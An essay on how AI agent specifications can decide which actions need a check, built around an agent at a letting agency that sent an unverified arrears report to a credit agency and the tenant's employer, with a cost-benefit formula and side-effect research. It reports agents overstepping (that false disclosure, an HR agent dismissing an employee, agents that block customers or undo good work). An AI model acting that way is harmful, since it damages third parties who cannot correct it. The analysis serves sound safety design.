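The letting agency's AI agent would have paused before reporting the arrears only if something had required it to. An agent that paused before every action would be useless, so a model specification needs a rule for which actions require a pause. Developers could choose from three such rules.

- The sender rule treats an action as reversible if whoever acted can undo it or make up for it afterwards.
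- The disclosure rule treats an action as irreversible if it tells an outsider anything.
- The residue rule estimates how much harm would remain for the affected person after the best available repair, and holds the action for a check if the check is worth its cost.

*Revisable by Design* is close to the sender rule, since it counts a sent email as something the agent can make up for with a correction. It also scores each task by the share of available tools that change nothing or whose effects the agent can reverse exactly. A developer can conveniently calculate this score before the task starts, but it is therefore the same whether the agent is about to email the tenant or the tenant's employer. Under the sender rule, the agent could have done everything it did on 1 April without asking, because the letting agency had some remedy for each step.

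Waghmare and Sufi apply the disclosure rule, which would have stopped both the report and the email. The rule works even when the agent knows nothing about the tenant, but it would also stop the agent from inviting a contractor to a meeting.

### What a check is worth

The residue rule comes down to a short formula. Hold the action for a check when

p × q × r × H > c

- p is the chance that the action rests on a mistake.
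- q is the chance that the check catches the mistake.
- H is the harm the mistake would do to the affected person if nobody repaired it.
- r is the share of that harm left after repair.
- c is the cost of checking, including any harm the delay does.

Without a check, mistakes leave the affected person with lasting harm of p × r × H on average. With a check, only the mistakes it misses do harm, so the average falls to p × (1 − q) × r × H. The check therefore prevents an average of p × q × r × H in lasting harm, and it is worthwhile if that is greater than the burden it imposes.

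The figures that follow are invented. Suppose 2% of the arrears in the letting agency's ledger are bookkeeping errors. Before reporting any arrears, the agent could message the tenant and wait a day, and 80% of wrongly accused tenants would reply in time with evidence. A false report to a credit agency and an employer does $5,000 of harm on average if nobody repairs it. Most tenants would lose much less, but a few would lose a job or a flat.

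The share of harm left after repair is 0.6. Corrections remove half the harm when someone finds the mistake, but one mistake in five is never found or repaired, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A sender can easily forget the mistakes nobody finds, because it only hears about the others.

The check is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $48. It costs about $3, which covers the message, a little staff time to read replies and a day's delay in chasing tenants who do owe rent. Over 1,000 tenants, the agency would spend $3,000 on checks and catch 16 of the 20 false reports, each of which would have left $3,000 of lasting harm.

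The figures don't have to be very accurate. The check is worth 16 times what it costs, so it would still cover its cost if only one entry in 800 were wrong, or if the average harm were about $313.

The letting agency would get a different answer from its own accounts. Once it has refunded the fee, asked for the entry's removal and written to the manager, it has nothing outstanding on its books, so it would put r at zero. The formula then gives 0.02 × 0.8 × 0 × $5,000 = $0, and the check looks like a waste of $3. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a zero for r makes the result zero whatever the other figures are. The agency could believe that half its arrears were errors and that each false report did $50,000 of harm, and the check would still look worthless. So it isn't enough for a specification to make a model consider how likely and severe a harm is if the model then measures reversibility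 from the sender's side.

### Testing the rules on other actions

Under the residue rule, the agent should sometimes charge a tenant without asking first. The tenant with $60 in the bank lost $85 in all from the $40 late fee, and was still out $45 after the refund. A check on the fee alone is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $45, or 72 cents, which is too little to justify asking.

This may seem harsh, since $45 matters much more to someone with $60 than to someone with $4,000. If it matters five times as much, the check is worth $3.60 and the answer changes. In practice the agency wouldn't need to settle this, because it could check the fee, the report and the email with one message to the tenant.

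Suppose an employee asks the agent to invite Sam to Thursday's planning meeting. The address book contains two Sams, one on the maintenance team and one who rents flat 4. If the agent picks the more likely one, it has a 5% chance of being wrong. Asking the employee would almost always settle it (q = 0.9). Nobody can make the wrong Sam forget the invitation, so r is 1, but the harm is a minute's confusion, worth perhaps $2. Asking is therefore worth about 9 cents, but interrupting the employee costs about $1. The agent should send the invitation and, if it goes to the wrong Sam, apologize and invite the right one.

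The answer changes if the meeting is titled "Evicting flat 4". The tool, the addressee and the chance of a mistake are the same, but learning of an eviction this way could do $1,000 of harm, so the check is worth $45.

| Action | Sender rule | Disclosure rule | Residue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the $40 late fee | Go ahead | Go ahead within an approved budget | Go ahead (check worth $0.72, costs $3) |
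| Report the arrears to the credit agency and employer | Go ahead | Ask | Check first (worth $48, costs $3) |
| Invite Sam to a planning meeting | Go ahead | Ask | Go ahead (worth $0.09, costs $1) |
| Invite Sam to a meeting called "Evicting flat 4" | Go ahead | Ask | Check first (worth $45, costs $1) |

Counting from the recipient's side makes every action irreversible, since nobody can give back the minute that the wrong Sam spent reading the invitation. Sunstein made the same point about losses in general. This is a problem for a rule that sorts actions into reversible and irreversible, because every action ends up in the second group. The residue rule avoids the problem because it depends on how much of the effect remains, not on whether any does.

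Another objection is that some messages are supposed to have lasting effects. A court judgment, a notice ending a tenancy and an accurate report of unpaid rent would be pointless if everyone could forget them. In the formula, p is the chance of a mistake, so the effects of a correct notice don't count as harm to prevent. The formula only helps decide how much care to take to get the notice right.

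Legal deadlines complicate this. Suppose the letting agency must serve a notice today or lose a month's rent of $1,200. Even if a mistaken notice does five times as much harm as the arrears report, the check is worth only $240, so under the formula the agent should serve the notice unchecked on the last day. A week earlier, the same check would have cost $3. An agent that knows a notice is due should start checking early, and a specification could reasonably exclude the cost of a deadline if the sender caused the rush.

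If the arrears are real, there is no mistake to catch, so the formula gives zero and does not count against sending the email to the employer. A specification therefore needs a separate rule about whether such a disclosure is justified at all. The requirement of proportion in OpenAI's (2025) rule on side effects is one example.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the reasoning behind such a check in the 1970s, while studying whether to develop wild land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who cannot reverse a development, but expects to learn more about its costs and benefits, should be more reluctant to go ahead than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because new information is useful only while both choices are open, and leaving the land alone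 keeps them open.

The arrears report has the same structure. Suppose a correct report is worth $100 to the letting agency because it gets tenants to pay.

- If the agent never reports, nobody gains or loses anything, so the value is $0.
- If it reports at once, the agency gains $100 in 98% of cases and the tenant is left with $3,000 of harm in 2%, which averages $98 − $60 = $38.
- If it asks the tenant and waits a day, only a fifth of the mistakes get through, which averages $98 − $12 − $3 = $83.

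Someone who compared only the first two options would approve the report, because $38 is better than nothing. Waiting adds another $45, the $48 from the formula minus the $3 cost of the check. A specification that requires only that an action's benefits outweigh its risks would not account for this gain from waiting.

The sum also adds the agency's gains to the tenant's losses as if one person received both. Reporting immediately makes the agency $98 better off and the tenant $60 worse off on average, so the agency has no financial reason to wait unless someone requires it to count the tenant's loss.

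Waiting has a value only if someone learns something in the meantime, and sometimes the delay itself does harm. Suppose a sensor in the building detects carbon monoxide, and 30% of such alarms are false. If the agent sends a false warning, the tenants lose a night's sleep, which we value at $50. Nobody can give that sleep back, so r is 1. A check that catches 80% of false alarms is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.8 × $50 = $12. But if the check takes an hour, and that delay adds a one in a thousand chance of a death whenever the alarm is real, then valuing a life at $10 million makes the expected harm from waiting 0.7 × 0.001 × $10 million = $7,000. The agent should warn everyone now and send the all-clear later if the alarm turns out to be false. So c has to include harm to anyone waiting for the message, as well as the sender's time.

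### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for results, have tried to build similar reasoning into the reward. A reward for crossing a room quickly gives a robot no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty, so that the agent receives

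reward − β × d

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets how much that matters. An absolute ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot from ever making an omelette, because it couldn't break the eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the vase.

A simple way to measure d is to give the maximum penalty whenever the agent can no longer get back to the baseline, but then breaking one vase receives the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In one of the researchers' tests, a robot must push a box out of its way, either sideways, where the box remains movable, or down into a corner, where it stays for good. The robot can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so the all-or-nothing penalty gave it no reason to avoid the corner.

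The disclosure rule has the same weakness. Once someone has approved the email about the tenant, the rule gives the agent no reason to send it to one manager instead of the whole personnel department, because it classes both choices as irreversible.

Krakovna and her colleagues propose a graded measure called relative reachability. In its simplest form, it is the share of all possible situations that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. If there were ten possible situations and an action put three out of reach, the penalty would be 0.3. A push into the corner puts more situations out of reach than a push to the side, so its penalty is larger.

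The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for irreversible changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this penalty took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The researchers instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and they follow both versions forward so that delayed harm counts. In the tenant's case, the delayed harm would include a promotion that the manager decides against in May.

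In their tests, relative reachability with this baseline avoided all the bad incentives they had identified, though they don't call it a complete solution. But it still measures what the agent can reach, and it weights every lost situation equally, so the tenant's lost chance of a cheap car loan would count no more than a lost chance to restore an old file name.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticise such measures for considering only the agent's own future abilities. They instead add to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others in the same environment will be able to do afterwards. In the basic version, the agent finishes its task and the others then act in the environment it leaves. Weights called caring coefficients set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. When the weight on others is zero, the agent ignores them,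 much as the letting agency does when it sets r at zero.

This is the better starting point for a model specification because it counts what the tenant, the lender and the manager can still do. It also allows side effects that people welcome. Alamdari and colleagues quote a remark from earlier safety research: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

In one of their versions, the agent gets less reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but no extra reward for leaving them better off. This would suit OpenAI's rule that a model must not pursue goals of its own, since the agent gains nothing by doing good uninvited. Alamdari and colleagues warn, however, that such an agent might still do harm and then do just enough good to balance it. The letting agency's agent could damage the tenant's name at work and waive two late fees, and the tenant would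 seem no worse off overall.

Both groups tested their ideas in small simulated grids where they could list every possible state. Nobody can list the possible states of a manager's opinion, so an office agent could not simply run these methods, but they are useful for thinking about what to count.

### Guessing at somebody else's circumstances

The agent usually knows little about the affected person. It doesn't know whether the tenant has $60 in the bank, has just applied for a loan or works for a suspicious manager. Critics could fairly object that the agent would have to make up such facts to follow a rule that depends on them.

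Alamdari and colleagues offer a partial answer with a method designed for agents that know little about the people they affect. The agent considers several possible descriptions of those people and assigns each a probability. If one tenant in ten has so little money that a late fee causes $45 of further charges, the average lasting loss from a wrongful fee is $4.50, and the agent doesn't need to know which tenant it is dealing with. Another version of the method considers only the worst case that has any chance of being true. It would put the loss at $45 for every tenant, and an agent using it to decide whether to send an email would have to assume that every manager is about to dismiss someone. This version might suit a few very dangerous actions, but an office agent that followed it would send almost nothing.

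Finding out more is sometimes the wrong response. If an agent looked up the tenant's bank balance to estimate the harm from a $40 fee, the loss of privacy would be worse than the harm the lookup prevented. Asking the tenant whether the rent has been paid is less intrusive and more useful.

An agent can also rely on professional norms when it doesn't know the person affected. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec treats following relevant social and professional norms as part of acting with care. A careful debt collector would hesitate to discuss a debt with someone's employer even without knowing anything about that employer, and an agent can start with the same caution.

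A harder problem is that the letting agency has a reason to underestimate r and H. If it can choose the figures, it can make any check look not worth making. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should decide which actions have a high impact and tie the decision to specific tools, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. Similarly, a specification could, for example, set high defaults for r and H whenever a message makes a negative claim about someone to a person with power over their job, home, credit or liberty, and let the agent lower them only for a stated reason.

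This would combine two of the rules. The disclosure rule would flag messages to outsiders, which are fairly easy to detect, and the residue rule would then determine which of them need a check. The invitation to the planning meeting would pass and the email to the manager would wait, without anyone having to estimate the harm precisely.

### Whom to ask, and how often

More checks can make each one less effective. If q for the arrears report fell from 17% to 5% over a session, as refusals did in Anthropic's test with planted commands, the value of the check would fall from $10.20 to $3.00, exactly what it costs. These figures are rough, because approving code is different from approving emails, but they show how a needless question can reduce the value of a necessary one. The cost of each check should therefore include its effect on the next.

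Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs suggests how often a cautious agent would ask. Of 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. A cruder rule, which asked only before the most severe types of action, cut requests in attack-free runs by 43%, but it would have stopped only 9 of the 29 attacks that their safeguard would have stopped. Asking less often is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to ask about the right actions.

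Many checks don't need the user. Asking an employee about the arrears would have put q close to zero, because the employee would have looked at the same ledger. The agent could instead have compared the ledger with the agency's bank statement, which would have shown the March payment.

Checking a whole batch can take even less work per report. Suppose the agent is about to report 1,000 tenants, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty import has made every report false. With the other figures unchanged, a check that would reveal this is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.6 × $5,000 × 1,000 = $24,000. An employee might need half an hour to compare a few entries with the bank's records. Michigan's false fraud findings were an error of this kind.

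### Before sending

An agent can also lower the expected residue without asking anybody, by changing what it sends.

The easiest step to reverse is writing a draft and leaving it unsent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mention a type of failure that Microsoft's security testers identified, in which a personnel department's agent dismisses an employee when its user only wanted advice on managing poor performance. A draft dismissal letter doesn't harm the employee unless someone sends it or leaves it where colleagues can read it.

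If the message should go out eventually, the agent can hold it until a reply arrives or a fixed time passes. The hold needs a limit, such as the single check that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend, after which the agent either goes ahead or hands the decision to a person. Alamdari and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations, where an agent penalized for its effects on others only when it finished might have an incentive never to finish. A small penalty for each extra step can remove that incentive.

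The agent can send the message to fewer people. Emailing three lawyers separately, so that none of them learns about the others, takes no more effort than emailing them together. The agent can do this without calculating anything or interrupting the user. Likewise, writing to one manager is better than writing to a shared personnel inbox, because each extra reader is another person to correct and may pass the claim on.

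It can also leave things out. The agent wrote to the employer partly to ask whether the tenant still worked there, and it could have asked this without mentioning money.

If the agent has to include a claim, it can word it as unconfirmed. "Our records don't show a payment for March, and we are checking with the tenant" was true even while the ledger was wrong. A later correction then adds to the first message instead of contradicting it, and the manager has a reason to wait before forming a view. But a lender's software may ignore doubts noted in a credit file, so the agent should wait for the tenant's answer before reporting to the credit agency.

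These steps are worthwhile partly because nothing the agent does later can replace them. *Revisable by Design* makes this point about its own classes of action, arguing that once an agent has taken an action it can only compensate for, better planning cannot avoid the burden of compensating. The only remedies are better tools and delaying such actions until later in the task.

### After an error

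The agent should tell everyone who received the false claim and the person it concerned. It can do this only if it has kept a list of recipients. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that agents usually go ahead without recording what they didn't know or what they assumed. A useful log entry for 1 April would be "no March payment in the ledger, not compared with the bank, sent to the credit agency and one manager". With that entry, an employee could find the cause and all the recipients in a minute.

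The tenant should hear first, or at the same time as the others. Otherwise the manager may raise the matter at work before the tenant knows, and a surprised answer could sound guilty. The tenant may also know of people missing from the agency's list, such as a colleague the manager has talked to. Some tenants may not want their employer to get a second letter at all, so the agency should ask them first, unless the manager is about to act on the false claim.

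This duty should not cover an email that the agent cancelled before it went out, because telling the tenant about it would only cause worry. But once someone outside the agency has read the claim, the default should be to tell the tenant, even if the agency thinks it has fixed everything. The agency has reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of a complaint or a lawsuit, so its view of whether the tenant needs to know is not a good guide.

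### Can a user waive somebody else's risk?

OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec lets a user or developer waive its rule on side effects, which is reasonable when the user would bear the loss. But when the letting agency waives the check, the tenant bears the harm. The waiver is also poor evidence that the risk is small, since the agency would save $3 however large the risk was.

The formula suggests a compromise in which users can waive only their own share of the harm. Suppose a false report would cost the letting agency $100 of the $5,000, in staff time, and the tenant the other $4,900. If the agency waives its share, the check is still worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.6 × $4,900 = $47, and the agency should still run it. If the tenant were really free to refuse, they could waive the rest, for example by agreeing in advance that the agency may contact their employer about rent.

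Users can still give the agent relevant facts. "I phoned the tenant this morning and she agrees she hasn't paid" makes a mistake much less likely, while "Don't bother checking" contains no information about the tenant. A specification could have models treat the first statement as evidence, with some caution if the user has a reason to invent it, and ignore the second when the harm would fall on somebody else.

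There are good arguments against restricting users in this way. People impose risks on others all the time without asking them, and often should. A journalist exposing a corrupt official doesn't need the official's consent, and a parent who reports a violent neighbour shouldn't have to ask the neighbour first. An agent that insisted on contacting the accused could put its user in danger. The restriction should therefore require only that the agent take reasonable care to get a damaging claim right before sending it, without needing the affected person's consent or any contact with them. A journalist can meet that requirement with documents and a second source.

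The letting agency pays for the check but gets little of the benefit. People already accept similar costs elsewhere, such as paying to maintain a car's brakes partly for the sake of pedestrians. An employee who dislikes the delay can also type the email by hand, which limits what any specification can achieve. But that employee still has to look at the claim, a small safeguard that is lost when an agent works through a list of a thousand tenants.

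A hold also leaves the decision with the user. Mowshowitz reports that under the 2026 Model Spec the model should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, and offer safer alternatives where it can. Checking a claim about the tenant would extend this practice to someone outside the conversation. If the tenant doesn't reply within a day, the letting agency can go ahead.

In a harder case, the tenant replies with a bank statement showing the payment, and the letting agency tells the AI agent to send the report anyway. The report is then almost certainly wrong, and there is nothing left to check. The agent would be passing on a claim it has good reason to think false, and a specification's rules on honesty and harm should decide whether a user may order that.
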